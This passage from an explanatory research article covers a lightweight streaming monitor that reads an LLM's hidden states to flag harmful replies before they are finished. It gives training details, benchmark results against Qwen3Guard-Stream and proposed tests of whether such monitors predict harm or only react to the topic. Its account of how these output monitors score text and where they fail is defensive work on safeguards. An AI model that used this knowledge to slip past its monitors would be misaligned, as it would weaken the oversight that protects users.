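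The support score recognises safe and calming replies, to prevent false alarms when a conversation is emotional but harmless. The third score, r, compares the current hidden state h with a summary p of the request. It learns from pairs of safe and unsafe replies to the same request, and training pushes the unsafe reply's score above the safe one's. Because the score is linear, the request cancels out of this comparison:

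r(h_unsafe − p) − r(h_safe − p) = w · (h_unsafe − h_safe),

where w is the list of weights. This part of the training therefore can't reward the monitor for recognising a dangerous request, which makes it a good safeguard against reacting to the topic. The hazard score has no such protection.

The monitor adds a multiple of r to the hazard score and subtracts a multiple of the support score. It smooths the resulting raw score with a running average that gives the newest token a weight of 0.3. If the raw score jumps and stays at its new level, the average covers about half the jump within two tokens, so smoothing adds little delay. The three scores need only 387 trained parameters. Running the monitor on Qwen3-8B increased the time to write a reply by 2.34%, compared with 79.40% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream.

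The researchers used two sets of subtly harmful replies to measure how often a harmful reply scored higher than a harmless one. Guessing would give 50%. With Qwen3-8B, the monitor scored 71.4% on DiaSafety, a set of conversations, and 85.8% on Harmful Advice. Qwen3Guard-Stream scored 68.3% and 82.2%. The two systems' confidence intervals overlap on both sets. These scores use the running average at the end of each reply, so they measure how well the monitor judges finished text, not how well it predicts harm.

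In a separate test of early alarms, the researchers set the threshold so that the monitor would fire on at most 10% of safe examples in a calibration set. The test requests were all harmful, and the monitor fired on between 47% and 74% of them within 64 tokens, depending on the model and the test set. On average, this withheld between 24 and 42 tokens per reply. The researchers counted alarms without checking whether the reply would have become harmful, so some of the withheld tokens may have belonged to refusals.

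A monitor that flags 10% of safe replies has too many false positives to end replies by itself in a product. It could pause them for a further check, although one in ten safe replies would then stop briefly.

### Separating prediction from a reaction to the topic

Like streaming guards, this monitor may raise early alarms because it predicts a harmful reply, or only because the subject is dangerous. Matched replies to the same request, like the pairs that exposed the first version of HaloGuard 2.0, can show whether a monitor uses the reply at all. But they can't fully test prediction, because two replies have identical hidden states for as long as their openings match, so the monitor has to score them the same.

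A better test would keep the request fixed, stop a reply at several points, and have the model finish it 20 times from each. Suppose 2 of the 20 endings are harmful from token 20, but 15 of 20 are harmful from token 40. A monitor that predicts harm should score token 40 much higher, while one that reacts to the request would score both about the same. Researchers would also have to confirm that the text up to token 40 was still harmless, since otherwise the monitor could be detecting harm that had already appeared.

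Another test would insert harmless material before the onset, such as a longer introduction on the same subject. If the monitor predicts harm, its alarm should move later with the onset, while an alarm caused by the topic would stay near the beginning. Researchers should also record the score before the first word of the reply. If that score would already have triggered the alarm in most of the same cases, monitoring the reply added little.

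OpenAI's recall figures measure whether the whole monitor flagged a case, so they don't show when each activation classifier fired or what the model would have written next. A classifier that reacts to the topic can still be useful if it only pauses the reply, because a second check decides whether to block it. But its false alarms would mostly affect people who work in biology or computer security, who would have to wait more often than other users.
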